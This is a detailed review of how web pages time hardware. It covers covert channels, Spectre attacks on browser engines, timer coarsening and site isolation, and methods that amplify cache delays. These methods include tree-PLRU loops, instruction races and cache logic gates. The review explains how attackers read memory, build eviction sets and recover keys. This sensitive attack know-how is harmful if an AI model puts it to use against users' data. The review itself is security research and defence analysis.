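Schwarz and colleagues used a clock of this kind to build a covert channel through main memory. The sender was an ordinary program in a virtual machine with no network hardware, and the receiver was a script in a browser on the same computer, outside the virtual machine. A memory chip stores data in rows, which are grouped into banks. To read from a row, the chip first copies the whole row into the bank's *row buffer*. If the next access is to a different row in the bank, it takes longer than another access to the same row, because the chip has to replace the buffer's contents. The researchers measured about 225 cycles for an access to the same row and about 247 for an access to a different one.

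The sender and receiver agreed on a bank in advance, and each used its own row in it. The receiver repeatedly timed accesses to its row. To send a 1, the sender accessed its own row, which pushed the receiver's row out of the buffer. To send a 0, it did nothing. The script had to locate suitable data without knowing any addresses. The operating system assigns large pages of 2 megabytes only when a program first uses them, which makes the first access noticeably slow. A slow access therefore marked the start of a page, and the position within the page gave enough of the physical address. After each measurement, the script also had to evict the data from the processor's cache so that the next access would reach the memory chip.

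The researchers sent a 3-kilobyte file at 11 bits a second without errors. At that speed, sending a 128-bit key takes less than 12 seconds. The transfer stayed reliable on a busy machine as long as one core was free. The experiment shows how data can leave an isolated virtual machine, not how to break into one, because the attacker needs a program inside it from the start. Such a leak can happen without a network card if the computer also runs a browser.

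### Blurring every event

Kohlbrenner and Shacham didn't expect browser makers to find and remove every clock one by one, so they adapted fuzzy time, the VAX kernel's scheme of random ticks. They designed a browser called Fermata in which everything a script can observe passes through queues that open only at such ticks. Fermata existed only on paper, but they built a partial version of it, Fuzzyfox, into Firefox.

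Firefox queues a page's events and handles them in order. Fuzzyfox adds a recurring pause to that queue. During each pause, the browser waits for a randomly chosen interval to end, then sets its clocks to the current time, rounded down. At every other pause, it also sends the web requests that have accumulated. The clocks do not change between pauses, so they never tick while a script is running and counting loop steps. The ticks between its runs come at irregular intervals, which makes the calibration unreliable. In tests with a 100 ms clock and pauses averaging 50 ms apart, interpolation no longer improved either performance.now() or the subtitle clock.

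The delays were hardly noticeable at fine settings and considerable at coarse ones. Kohlbrenner and Shacham loaded a page of Google search results ten times with each browser:

| Browser | Average load time |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.82 s |
| Fuzzyfox, 5 ms clock | 0.94 s |
| Fuzzyfox, 10 ms clock | 1.03 s |
| Fuzzyfox, 50 ms clock | 2.09 s |
| Fuzzyfox, 100 ms clock | 2.86 s |
| Tor Browser | 3.78 s |

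Requests made at the same time leave together, so their number hardly affects the delay. But when each script loads the next, as on many modern pages, every request must wait for its own tick. At 100 ms, Fuzzyfox could also draw at most 20 frames a second, compared with 60 in Firefox. Kohlbrenner and Shacham thought that ordinary users would tolerate 5 ms and Tor Browser users 100 ms, but they had not tested how the browser felt in interactive use.

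The 5 ms setting provides much less protection than the 100 ms setting. "Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times" estimates that Fermata can leak at most one symbol per average interval between ticks, which is half the clock's step. A 100 ms clock therefore allows up to 20 symbols a second, and a 5 ms clock allows up to 400. The paper aimed to limit leaks to 50 bits a second for general use and 10 for sensitive work.

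Some attacks remain practical even at 50 bits a second. One earlier timing attack used the colour of links to find out which addresses a user had visited, checking 60 or more a second. Kohlbrenner and Shacham cite an estimate that a usable profile of a person may take over 10,000 addresses. Checking 10,000 takes just under three minutes at 60 a second, a little over three at 50, and about 17 at 10. Fuzzy time should work better against cache attacks, because it may completely hide their delays of around 100 ns, whereas a page-drawing attack can lengthen its delays to match the clock.

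Fuzzyfox could not guarantee even those limits, because it did not cover every route by which a script can observe events. It delayed outgoing web requests but not incoming data, so a cooperating server could still help to time events. When Schwarz and colleagues tested it with their own methods, the resolution of the message channel coarsened from 12 µs in Firefox to 45 ms in Fuzzyfox, and that of repeated callbacks from 4 ms to 100 ms. But Fuzzyfox delayed only the main thread's queue, and workers have their own queues. Between workers, a message channel still had a resolution of 1.1 ms and a broadcast channel 0.76 ms. The researchers recommended delaying the messages themselves, which would also affect ordinary pages less than delaying every event. Two later research designs, Deterministic Browser and JavaScript Zero, also tried to control all these sources of time.

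The counting thread still ran at 2 ns in Fuzzyfox, as in Firefox. A worker that adds to a number in shared memory doesn't wait for any event, so the browser has nothing to delay. Kohlbrenner and Shacham had foreseen this, and the only remedy they saw within Fermata was to turn shared memory back into message passing. Browser makers still released SharedArrayBuffer, then withdrew it when researchers published Spectre in 2018, according to *Clocks* (2020), a page in XS-Leaks, a public catalogue of leaks between websites.

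## Browsers turn from coarse clocks to separate processes, 2018 to 2026

Until 2018, a web page that timed the cache could only detect the activity of other programs. The main targets were encryption programs, which use the same key repeatedly, and their developers could harden that code. Spectre allowed a script to read data in the memory of its own process, even if no program was using the data at the time.

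Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues worked at Google on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Their 2019 paper, *Spectre is here to stay*, explained what this meant for browsers. One browser process could then hold pages from several websites, and V8 kept them apart with software checks. Spectre's first examples bypassed array checks. V8 also checked an object's type before a script used it, but a processor can run ahead before that check finishes too.

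An attacker can exploit a function that expects objects whose second field holds a memory address. The attacker calls it many times with such objects, until the processor predicts that the next one will be of the same type. The attacker then passes in an object whose second field holds an ordinary number of the attacker's choosing. Before the processor detects the mistake, it treats that number as an address, reads whatever is stored there and leaves a trace of the value in the cache.

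The V8 engineers used weaknesses like this one to build a "universal read gadget", a function that returns the data stored at any address in the process. Their C++ version used rdtsc and read more than a kilobyte a second with 99.99 percent accuracy. Their JavaScript version had only a coarse timer but still read more than 10 bytes a second. At 10 bytes a second, reading a megabyte takes over a day, but an attacker who has found a 32-byte login token can read it in about three seconds.

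Spectre also removed the protection that a coarse clock had given to secrets that pass through the cache only once. The secret stays in memory and the attacker's own script triggers the read, so the script can repeat the read often enough for a coarse clock to measure the timing difference.

### The emergency measures of January 2018

Browser makers first responded by making their clocks coarser again. *In Search of Lost Time* (Rokicki, Maurice and Laperdrix, 2021) reconstructs the changes version by version. Firefox went from 5 µs to 20 µs in version 57.0.4, then to 2 ms in version 59, and finally to 1 ms with jitter in version 60. Chrome 64 went from 5 µs to 100 µs and added jitter. Safari moved to 1 ms. Browser makers also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which stopped the counting thread from working as a timer.

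Browsers added the jitter to defeat interpolation. If the official timer ticks at unpredictable moments, the same event may leave nine loop steps before the next tick on one run and five on another. The script then has to repeat the measurement and average the results.

According to Mcilroy and colleagues, Chrome shipped its timer changes early because they were an easy way to slow attackers. The engineers did not expect the changes to keep working, because Schwarz and his co-workers had already got around such limits in 2017. The V8 team also argued that attackers could amplify a small timing difference by repeating a fast or slow operation until the differences added up.

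They put the argument in general terms. If *C*(*n*) is the reading of a clock after *n* processor steps, they require that it never runs backwards and that it has an average rate *r* and a fixed bound *B* such that

|*C*(*n*) − *rn*| ≤ *B* for every *n*.

Clocks with steps of 100 µs and 100 ms both meet this definition. A clock with jitter also meets it, as long as the jitter cannot push the clock arbitrarily far from the true time, as in the VAX kernel's fuzzy time. Once the accumulated difference is too large for *B* to hide, a single reading reveals it, so a larger *B* only makes the attacker wait longer.

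A more sophisticated clock might hide the time that the processor saves through caches and predictions by advancing as if every access had been slow. It would then run further and further ahead of real time. To stay within *B*, the machine would have to pause regularly until real time caught up, and these pauses would cancel out the time saved by the cache. Mcilroy and colleagues conclude that such a machine might as well have no cache.

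This reasoning shows that a leak is always possible, but not how fast it is, so the measured speed is more telling. At 10 bytes (80 bits) a second, it already exceeds the 50 bits a second that Kohlbrenner and Shacham had set as their target for general browsing.

### The cost of repairing the code

V8 could also stop its compiled code from leaking data, without changing the clocks. One method, *masking*, adds arithmetic that turns an out-of-range array position into zero. It works even when the processor has mispredicted the range check, because the arithmetic does not depend on a branch. Another method puts a barrier instruction at every branch so that the processor waits for the outcome. The V8 team measured how much several such methods slowed Octane, a set of JavaScript speed tests.

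| Countermeasure | Effect on Octane |
|---|---|
| Barrier instruction at every branch | 2.8 times slower |
| Replacement of every indirect jump | 1.52 times slower |
| Masking of array positions | 10% slower |
| Masking of all reads that depend on a check | 19% slower |

None of these methods covers every form of Spectre. In one form, the processor lets a read run before an earlier write to the same address, so the read briefly returns the old value. The engineers found no effective way to block this in software. Blocking it would have required redesigning the compiler's last stage, reviewing the rest of V8, and adding protections for the C++ code that nobody had yet designed. Simple countermeasures were also fragile. A colleague who was making the compiler faster accidentally removed some of the masking, because the extra arithmetic has no effect in normal operation.

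Chrome shipped some of these protections in versions 64 to 67, but they would also have had to cover the millions of lines of C++ in the rest of the browser. Google stopped relying on them and moved to separate processes. Other companies, including Cloudflare, made different tradeoffs. Cloudflare runs its customers' code on shared servers and chose not to give each customer its own process.

### Site isolation and cross-origin isolation

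*Site isolation* puts pages from different websites into different operating-system processes. The processor and operating system keep each process's memory separate. A script can still exploit the processor to read anything in its own process's memory, but that memory no longer contains other sites' pages.

Embedded content remained a problem because a page can include images and scripts from other sites without their permission. The browser normally prevents the page's script from reading such an image, but it still loads the image into the page's process, where a Spectre attack can read it.

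*Cross-origin isolation* addresses this. An *origin* is narrower than a site, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com are different origins within the same site. To enable isolation, a website sends two headers, which are short instructions that accompany a page. Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy (COOP) cuts the page's connections to windows from other origins, so that the browser can give the page its own process. Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy (COEP) blocks embedded content unless its owner permits the embedding. The process then contains only the page's data and data that other sites have agreed to share.

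A precise clock doesn't let a Spectre attack in such a process steal anything new, so browser makers were willing to restore the features they had withdrawn. Developers wanted precise timers for animation and performance measurement, and SharedArrayBuffer for multithreaded programs. Firefox 79 restored shared memory to isolated pages in 2020 and gave them a 20 µs clock without jitter. Chrome relied on site isolation at first and returned to a 5 µs clock with jitter for all pages in version 72. According to the timeline in Rokicki's *Side Channels in Web Browsers* (2022), Chrome 92 offers shared memory and a 5 µs clock with jitter to pages that send the two headers.

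Many websites could not use these headers because the sites relied on advertisements or sign-in windows from companies that had not given permission. In 2025, desktop Chrome added a third header, Document-Isolation-Policy, which lets a single document isolate itself. A frame that uses it can have shared memory even when the page around it is not isolated, which the older headers did not allow.

### What the finer clocks gave back to attackers

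Pages in separate processes still share hardware. Rokicki and colleagues point out that isolation doesn't prevent attacks that time this shared hardware, or Spectre-like attacks that cross from one process to another. Until then, only the coarse clocks had hindered these attacks. The website that serves a page decides whether to send the headers that turn on cross-origin isolation, so an attacker can turn it on for their own site and get the better clock without the victim's agreement.

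Rokicki, Maurice and Laperdrix tested how much this helped an attacker. Their program ran Chrome and Firefox through Selenium, a browser automation tool, so that they could repeat the same tests on old and future versions. For each clock, they measured the shortest operation it could time and how long a measurement took. With interpolation, a measurement takes about one tick of the official timer. Jitter made the resolution hard to state, so they had the script distinguish cache hits from misses and recorded how many repetitions it needed to bring the error rate down to 5 percent.

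| Clock | Repetitions | Time for one hit-or-miss decision | Time to build an eviction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 88, ordinary page | 15 | 18 ms | about 10 minutes |
| Firefox 88, isolated page | 2 | 45 µs | about 50 s |
| Chrome 90 | 8 | 44 µs | about 50 s |
| Counting thread in shared memory | – | 20 ns | about 1 s |

In this test the script timed its own accesses, so it could repeat them without waiting for a victim.

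From the decision times, the researchers calculated the maximum speed of a covert channel through the cache. In Firefox 88, it is about 60 bits a second for an ordinary page and 50 million for a counting thread. They used these rates to conclude that an attacker could have a channel 800,000 times faster in Firefox 88 than in Firefox 78. Their slides also give 220,000 bits a second for Chrome 90 and for isolated pages that use Firefox's official timer. That seems to be a mistake, since one decision every 45 µs gives about 22,000 bits a second.

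The factor of 800,000 compares only the clocks. An attack also has to load data, evict it and wait for the victim, and a better timer does not speed up that work. The last column of the table is therefore a fairer guide. In Firefox, isolation made a measurement with the official timer 400 times faster, but building the eviction set only 12 times faster. With a counting thread, the gain is about 600-fold, enough that an attack that once needed a visitor to keep a page open for ten minutes would need only a glance. This supports the review's main finding that the shift to isolation re-enabled cache attacks, with more bandwidth than two years earlier.

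Rokicki later tested a different kind of working channel, which used a counting thread as its clock. A processor core passes operations to its execution units through a small number of *ports*, and two threads on the same core slow each other down when they compete for one. An ordinary program on the computer sent a 1 by keeping a port busy, and a script in the browser received it by timing its own instructions on that port. The channel carried 200 bits a second on a quiet machine, with 6 percent of the data frames lost. When the machine was also doing other work, the rate fell to 170 bits a second under a lighter load and 25 under a heavier one. Rokicki called the channel's bandwidth the best of any web-based covert channel, but it is far below 50 million bits a second.

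The same method worked against an artificial victim that ran different instructions depending on a secret bit. The script could tell the two cases apart in a single run from about 1,024 of the victim's instructions, and Rokicki named the timer as the main bottleneck. The experiment did not involve a real encryption program, so it does not yet show that a script can steal secrets this way. In Rokicki's thesis, a related technique identified the generation of a visitor's processor within 12 seconds, with 92 percent accuracy. It also works in Tor Browser. Isolating the script from other programs would not stop this technique, because it measures only the processor the script runs on.

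### How coarse the official timers are now

The W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2021) sets the official timer's step at 100 µs, or coarser if the browser chooses, and at 5 µs for cross-origin isolated pages. Yoav Weiss announced the matching change for Chrome in *Request for position*, a message to the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine. Chrome would coarsen the clock to 100 µs for ordinary pages, even on computers with site isolation, and give cross-origin isolated pages 5 µs, even on Android phones without site isolation.

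Geoff (2021), replying on the same mailing list, asked whether Weiss had considered that isolated pages could use the precise clock for timing attacks other than Spectre. The Rokicki review measured this weakness. The new rule restricts a script in an advertisement on an ordinary page, because the script cannot change that page's headers, but it hardly restricts a script on the attacker's own website.

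Browser makers can change their settings with any release, and the W3C published a new draft of its text in September 2026, so the table gives the date of each setting.

| Browser or rule | Ordinary page | Isolated page | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C rule | 100 µs or coarser | 5 µs | June 2021 |
| Chrome | 100 µs | 5 µs | March 2021 |
| Firefox | 1 ms with jitter | 20 µs | April 2021 |
| Safari | 1 ms | – | January 2018 |
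| Firefox with fingerprinting protection, as in Tor Browser | 100 ms with jitter | 100 ms with jitter | October 2020 |

In the discussion of the W3C rule, annevk (2020) mentioned the fingerprinting setting and added that Firefox could lower its timer step on isolated pages to 5 µs. A test in Firefox's source code (Searchfox) checks only that steps are at least 100 µs, or 5 µs on isolated pages, so Firefox's coarser values pass.

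A script with shared memory can use a counting thread as its timer, so access to SharedArrayBuffer matters more than the differences between browsers' clocks. *Hacky Racers* (2022) reported that Tor Browser still blocked SharedArrayBuffer completely, while Firefox and Chrome blocked it for websites that had not opted in to isolation.

### Attacks on the process boundary

Separate processes protect a page only if the browser puts the attacker's page in a different one. *Spook.js* (Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues, 2022) exploited Chrome's separation of sites rather than origins. If a company lets users publish pages under the same registered domain as its login page, an attacker's page can end up in the same process as the login page, where Spook.js could read the login page's memory. Chrome also put several extensions into one process, and a malicious extension read usernames and passwords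 from the password manager LastPass. Google responded by separating extensions from one another, starting with Chrome 92. For websites, the remedy was to host users' pages under a different registered domain.

Safari was more exposed because a page that opened another site in a new window shared a process with it, as Kim, van Schaik and colleagues (2023) found in *iLeakage*. Once a visitor clicked on an attacker's page, the page could open Gmail, for example, and read the inbox. The attack also recovered passwords that a password manager had filled in. Safari's 1 ms clock didn't prevent this, because iLeakage used a race between operations, rather than a clock, to tell cache hits from misses. Apple added a setting that moved such windows into another process, but when the paper was published the setting was off by default and only Mac users could turn it on.

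In 2025, two more attacks exploited predictions that Apple's newer processors make about data. *SLAP* (Kim, Genkin and Yarom, 2025) uses the processor's guess about the address of the next read, which is based on the pattern of earlier reads. *FLOP* (Kim, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) uses the processor's guess about the value that a read will return. If the guess is wrong, the processor briefly computes with data that the program should never have touched. SLAP recovered email content and browsing activity from Safari, while FLOP recovered location history, calendar entries and credit card details from Safari and Chrome. Apple told the researchers that it planned a security update and said publicly that it saw no immediate risk to users.

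These attacks found the victim's data in the attacker's own process, so they are evidence against incomplete separation more than against separation itself. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), from the security research group VUSec, tests both. Its attack exploits just-in-time compilers, which translate frequently used code into machine code while a program runs. These compilers regularly discard old machine code and put new code in the same memory, but the processor may still predict that a certain jump leads to the start of the old code. If the attacker triggers that jump again, the processor briefly starts executing in the middle of the new code. It can then skip a masking step, or run constants that the attacker chose because their bytes also form instructions.

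On Linux, VUSec turned this into a complete attack on the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary program can give the kernel small filter programs, which the kernel compiles and runs. The attack used them to read arbitrary memory at 8 bytes a second on recent Intel processors with all the default protections on. That was fast enough to follow the kernel's records to another process and copy the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password. The boundary between processes failed here because the kernel can reach every process's memory. But the attacker must already be running a native program on the machine, and browser timer rules don't apply to native programs.

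The results for sandboxes were weaker. Oracle's GraalVM can run untrusted scripts, and in its strictest mode it masks every memory access, much as V8's engineers had tried to do. VUSec's code could jump past the mask, but GraalVM's compiling and memory clean-up erased the stale predictions before the attack could use them. In Firefox, the predictions survived on Intel processors. The researchers estimated that a page could read tens of bytes a second, but they had not built a full browser exploit. They chose Firefox because it had not yet fully deployed site isolation, so pages from different tabs could still share a process.

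Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* describes how the software makers responded. Linux now clears the processor's jump predictions when it reuses memory for compiled filters, and Oracle is randomising where GraalVM places its compiled code. Mozilla considered clearing the predictions in Firefox too, but prioritised its work on site isolation.

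## Enlarging a small delay until a coarse clock can see it, 2019 to 2026

On an ordinary page, Chrome's official timer still advances in steps of 100 µs, about a thousand times as long as a cache miss. Interpolation and counting threads provide a finer clock, whereas amplification increases the time difference between a cache hit and a miss until it exceeds one step.

### What repetition costs

The obvious way to lengthen a delay is to repeat it, which takes about 1,250 repetitions with a 100 µs clock. McIlroy and colleagues used repetition in their JavaScript version of Spectre, which read about 10 bytes a second. Other researchers later used it on Cloudflare Workers, where the only clock was on a remote server.

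*Hacky Racers*, by Haocheng Xiao and Sam Ainsworth of the University of Edinburgh, explains that this is so slow because only a small part of each round's running time depends on the secret. The script also has to read the secret again in every round. Röttger and Janc (2021), security engineers at Google, point out that these repeated reads can weaken the attack if the leak succeeds only some of the time.

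Repetition can cancel out the difference it is meant to enlarge. Suppose that each round of a Flush+Reload loop removes a line from the cache, loads either that line or another one that is still cached, and then reloads the first line. If the middle step loads the removed line, it takes 100 ns and the reload takes 20 ns. If it loads the other line, these times are swapped. A round lasts 120 ns in both cases, so a million rounds also take the same time. With a fine clock, the attacker would time only the reload, but a coarse clock can measure only the whole loop.

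Spectre avoids this problem because its secret-dependent load runs while the processor waits for a slower branch decision, which hides how long the load took. Only the timing difference in the reload remains, and it adds up over repeated runs.

### One extra line and thousands of misses

Röttger and Janc published a Spectre demonstration at leaky.page that enlarges the delay after a single read of the secret. It exploits the cache's rule for choosing which line to discard.

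When a cache set is full, a good rule is to discard the line that has gone unused for longest. Tracking the exact order takes extra circuitry, so many processors use an approximation called *tree-PLRU* (tree-based pseudo-least-recently-used). A set with four places needs only three bits, which act as pointers. The top pointer selects the left or right pair of places, and each pair has a pointer to one of its two places. On a miss, the cache follows the pointers and replaces the line they lead to. After every access, hit or miss, it sets the pointers on the path to the line just used so that they point away from it.

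Xiao and Ainsworth explain the leaky.page method on a set of this size. The attacker fills the set with lines B and C on the left and E and D on the right, leaving the pointers so that B will be evicted next. The secret determines whether a fifth line, A, is loaded into the same set. The attacker then reads B, C, E, C, D, C repeatedly and never reads A.

If nothing loaded A, the four lines fit into the four places and every read is a hit. If something loaded A, then A took B's place, and the reads go as follows.

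| Access | Result | Left pair | Right pair | Next to be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (depends on the secret) | miss | A, C | E, D | E |
| B | miss | A, C | B, D | C |
| C | hit | A, C | B, D | D |
| E | miss | A, C | B, E | A |
| C | hit | A, C | B, E | B |
| D | miss | A, C | D, E | A |
| C | hit | A, C | D, E | E |
| B | miss | A, C | D, B | A |

A is never evicted, though it is often the next candidate. C shares a pair with A, so each read of C turns the top pointer towards the other pair, and the next miss replaces a line there. B, E and D share the two places on the right, and each has always just been evicted when the attacker reads it again. Half of all reads therefore miss for as long as the loop runs.

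These misses add little time, because the second-level cache still holds the data. If the first two cache levels have typical delays of 4 and 10 cycles, and the processor runs two cycles per nanosecond, each miss adds 3 ns. One pass of six reads takes 12 ns without A and 21 ns with it. After about 11,000 passes the difference reaches 100 µs, and the loop has run for 0.13 ms without A or 0.23 ms with it.

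The demonstration read 1 kilobyte a second from the memory of Chrome 88 on an Intel processor, and it also worked on Apple's M1 without major changes. A less stable variant read 8 kilobytes a second with a 5 µs clock, and another read 60 bytes a second with a clock of 1 ms or worse. With the coarser clock, the attack was more than 100 times slower, but it could still read a 32-byte login token in about half a second. The published version could reach only part of the process's memory, and Röttger and Janc did not think criminals could reuse it without significant changes. They presented it as a reason for website owners to adopt the isolation headers.

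### A race inside one processor core

The leaky.page loop reveals only whether something loaded a particular line into the first-level cache. Xiao and Ainsworth used it to time other short operations by exploiting *out-of-order execution*, in which a processor core starts an instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. Two sequences of instructions that don't depend on each other's results can therefore run at the same time within a single thread.

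The script writes two such sequences. One contains the operation to be timed, and the other is a chain of additions or multiplications of known duration. Both begin with the same value from main memory, so they start together when it arrives. Each ends by loading a different line into the same cache set. If the chain takes 60 ns, a 20 ns hit finishes before it and a 100 ns miss finishes after.

The order of the two final loads now depends on the delay. The script can't observe this order directly, but the order determines which places the lines occupy in the set. With one order, line A stays in the cache and the misses continue, as in the table. With the other, the cache discards A after a few reads, and every later read is a hit. The official timer can then measure the difference.

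On a 2 GHz Intel laptop processor, the race could distinguish operations that differed by 1 to 6 cycles, or 0.5 to 3 ns. Its resolution is about as fine as a counting thread's, but it needs no shared memory or second thread. It uses only arithmetic, branches, memory reads and a coarse clock, which a browser can hardly forbid. The race covers only short operations because a core can hold a limited number of unfinished instructions. The longest reference chain in the tests lasted about 140 cycles, or 70 ns.

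Replacing tree-PLRU with another rule would stop this loop, so Xiao and Ainsworth built two amplifiers that don't depend on tree-PLRU. One spreads the effect across many cache sets and works even if the cache discards lines at random. The other uses the core's division unit instead of the cache. It runs two sequences that both need the unit, which can't start a new division in every cycle. Sequences that start together need the unit at different times, but if one starts late, they collide, and the late sequence falls further behind and collides again in the next round.

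In Chrome 88, a Spectre attack built on the race and the tree loop leaked 4.3 kilobits a second with more than 88 percent accuracy, about 50 times the rate Mcilroy and colleagues achieved with repetition. Xiao and Ainsworth also replaced the timer in an existing method for building eviction sets with their own, and the method still succeeded every time. They call this the first eviction-set generator in JavaScript that works without SharedArrayBuffer. Oren and colleagues had built such sets in 2015, but with the finer official timers available then.

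Defences against Spectre do not stop the race, because one version of it involves no mispredicted instructions. Xiao and Ainsworth expect that only a processor that behaves as if it ran instructions strictly in order would rule out such races in general, and that such a processor would lose much of its speed.

### Converting one trace into another

*ShowTime* (Purnal, Bognar and colleagues, 2023) divides the attack into two phases. *Convert* turns one kind of trace into another that is easier to enlarge, and *amplify* turns the result into a long delay. Purnal and colleagues independently developed one such conversion, the race between two instruction sequences.

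Another conversion relies on the last-level cache of many Intel processors, which keeps a copy of everything in the smaller caches. When a line leaves the last-level cache, the processor also deletes it from the first-level caches. A victim on another core can therefore change what is in the attacker's first-level cache, where the tree loop can enlarge the effect. The researchers also converted effects that leave no lasting trace by themselves. They detected a delay of less than 20 ns that arose when two calculations on another core competed for an execution port, and they could tell whether a processor was running at 2.9 or 3.4 GHz. A further conversion, a race between two threads that write to the same memory, needs no clock.

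The usefulness of an amplifier depends partly on its *amplification ratio*, the slow running time divided by the fast one. If the ratio is *R* and the clock requires a difference of Δ, then

fast time = Δ / (*R* − 1) and slow time = *R*Δ / (*R* − 1).

The leaky.page loop has a ratio of about 1.3, so producing a 100 µs difference takes up to about 430 µs. Purnal and colleagues raised the ratio to 2.3 by choosing lines that also compete for places in the second-level cache, which makes each miss slower. Producing the same difference then takes about 180 µs.

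The largest difference an amplifier can reliably produce is just as important. A stray access by another program can push out the cache line the loop depends on, and this becomes more likely the longer the loop runs. In the researchers' tests, the leaky.page loop stopped working beyond about 500 µs. They reached differences of up to 5.1 ms by reading the protecting line more often, at a somewhat lower ratio of 1.6.

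Their strongest amplifier needs a native program, because it uses an Intel instruction that fetches a line and marks it as the first to be discarded. The attacker uses it to fetch two lines from the same cache set alternately. If neither was in the cache, each pushes the other out and every fetch is slow. If one was already there as an ordinary line, the other does not displace it, so both stay after the first round and every fetch is fast. Stray accesses rarely destroy this difference. The ratio is 10.1, and a single hit or miss can produce a difference of 350 ms.

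A person can see a difference that large. Fifteen volunteers watched a program print one word when the loop started and another when it stopped, either 16 or 166 ms later. They correctly identified the initial hit or miss 98.4 percent of the time. The researchers also built eviction sets using only the computer's calendar time in whole seconds. They did so once more with a simulated clock that ticked every ten seconds, which took almost six hours. Both clocks tick at intervals longer than 350 ms, but the test for an eviction set is more robust than an attack on a victim, because two lines in the same set keep displacing each other.

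The results were weaker in a browser. On an ordinary page in Chrome 108, with its 100 µs clock, the script found a fully correct eviction set in 176 of 250 runs, with a median time of 25 seconds. The 70 percent success rate excludes runs in which the initial collection of addresses contained no eviction set, which the researchers expected about 5 percent of the time.

### Computing with cache states

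In *The Gates of Time* (2023), Katzman, Kosasih and colleagues amplify a cache state by copying it. They treat a line in the cache as a 1 and a line outside it as a 0, and build logic gates that use these lines as inputs and outputs.

The simplest gate inverts its input, so the output line is cached only if the input line was not. The script first trains the processor to mispredict a branch that depends on a value in the input line, then runs that branch. The wrong path contains a short calculation followed by a load of the output line. If the input line is in the cache, the processor gets the value quickly and abandons the wrong path before reaching the load. If the input line is in main memory, the value arrives too late to stop the load, and the output line enters the cache.

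A gate that loads four outputs makes four inverted copies of its input, and a second layer of gates turns those into 16. Six layers make 4,096 copies, more than the 1,250 that a 100 µs clock requires. Cache size limits such a tree, so the researchers processed large trees one branch at a time and reused the space. A native program amplified the timing difference between a single cache hit and a miss to a median of more than 100 ms. In WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, the difference was just over 2 ms.

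Katzman and colleagues support these figures with a statistical test on 1,000 runs of each version. The test shows that the average times differ, but not how often a single run gives the right answer. Their results for finding eviction sets are better evidence. With Chrome's 0.1 ms clock, 83 of 100 runs found a correct set, although the paper also gives the success rate as 78 percent. The median time was about 11 seconds.

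A coarse clock also limits how often an attacker can observe the victim, since each measurement takes at least one tick. The researchers got around this with a method they call Prime+Store, which records a series of observations first, then amplifies and times each one. For each observation, a gate takes all the lines of an eviction set as inputs and loads a new output line if any of them is missing, so the output line records whether the victim has used the set. This allowed an observation every 0.33 µs, or about 300 per clock tick.

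They tested it on an old version of GnuPG that reveals its sequence of squarings and multiplications. GnuPG ran in a separate process, decrypting repeatedly. The records degrade as other programs use the cache, so each recording lasted less than a millisecond and covered only a small part of the calculation. They collected 100,000 recordings in almost ten hours and joined the overlapping pieces to recover the complete 457-bit key. Yarom and Falkner had obtained nearly all the bits of a GnuPG key from a single operation, using a fine clock and shared memory. The two attacks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a coarse clock can still greatly increase the work needed to steal a key.

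### How far the delay can grow

The table gives the largest difference that researchers demonstrated with each method and the clocks they used or simulated.

| Method | Largest difference | Clock | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | no fixed limit | any coarse clock | attacker must be able to repeat the leak |
| leaky.page tree loop | about 500 µs | 5 µs to 1 ms or worse | stray accesses to the same cache set |
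| Race with a tree loop | up to 100 µs | 5 µs | stray accesses to the same cache set |
| Chain reaction across cache sets | 100 µs | 5 µs | about 225 ns unless the script keeps refilling the sets |
| Chain reaction in the division unit | more than 5 µs | 5 µs | timer interrupts every 4 ms |
| Improved tree loop | 5.1 ms | 100 µs in Chrome | stray accesses to the same cache set |
| Intel prefetch instruction | 350 ms | up to 1 s, and 10 s once | needs native code and a suitable Intel cache |
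| Cache gates, native | more than 100 ms | 0.1 ms | noise and limited cache space |
| Cache gates, WebAssembly | more than 2 ms | 0.1 ms in Chrome | noise |

Interrupts limit most of these methods. An operating system regularly stops a running program to do other work on the same core. The division amplifier stores its growing delay only in unfinished instructions, and an interrupt clears those. On the test machine, interrupts came every 4 ms, and the difference stopped growing once the whole run approached that length. A difference stored in the cache can survive an interrupt, but only if the code that runs during the interruption doesn't disturb the cache lines involved.

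Amplification matters most for Tor Browser, which has a 100 ms clock. Xiao and Ainsworth say that most of their attacks would work with such a clock, and that Tor Browser now gains very little protection from blocking SharedArrayBuffer. But they did not demonstrate a timing difference of more than 100 µs, and Purnal and colleagues found that even an improved tree loop fails after a few milliseconds. None of these methods produced a 100 ms difference in one run from a web page. An attacker could combine amplification with repetition, which requires a victim that repeats the same operation, or start the loop just before a clock tick, which requires more precise control over the start.

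Xiao and Ainsworth reported their findings to Tor, Chrome, Firefox and Cloudflare. Tor Browser is based on Firefox, and its ticket on *Hacky Racers* points to a corresponding Mozilla bug report. Katzman and colleagues notified Google, Mozilla, Intel, AMD, Apple, Samsung and Arm. All of them acknowledged the problem but did not think it exposed their products to new threats. Google's response fits its earlier decision to rely on separate processes.

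### A delay that needs no amplification

Some delays are already long enough for a coarse clock to measure. An attacker can read a block of memory as large as the whole cache and time the full pass, so that the delays from many cache misses add up. Katzman and colleagues note that this works even with a clock step of 100 ms, but it shows only how busy the cache is, not which lines the victim used.

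Reading from a solid-state drive (SSD) in a browser is slower still, typically taking a few hundred microseconds, and longer if another program is using the drive. In 2025, researchers at Graz University of Technology used this slowdown to follow a computer user's activity in an attack called Secret Spilling Drive (The Hacker News, 2026). That attack needed a native program. In *FROST*, Weissteiner, Weiser and colleagues (2026) carried it out from a web page.

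FROST uses the Origin Private File System, a feature that lets a website store files on a visitor's drive without asking for permission. The website can't read other files on the drive, but it can time access to its own. The operating system's file cache would normally hide the drive's delays. To avoid this, the script creates a file larger than the computer's memory and reads small pieces from random positions, so nearly every read goes to the drive.

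With the 100 µs clock of an ordinary page, most readings were 100, 200 or 300 µs. The researchers therefore turned on cross-origin isolation for their own page to get the finer clock. They then trained a neural network to recognise the pattern of delays that each website or application caused.

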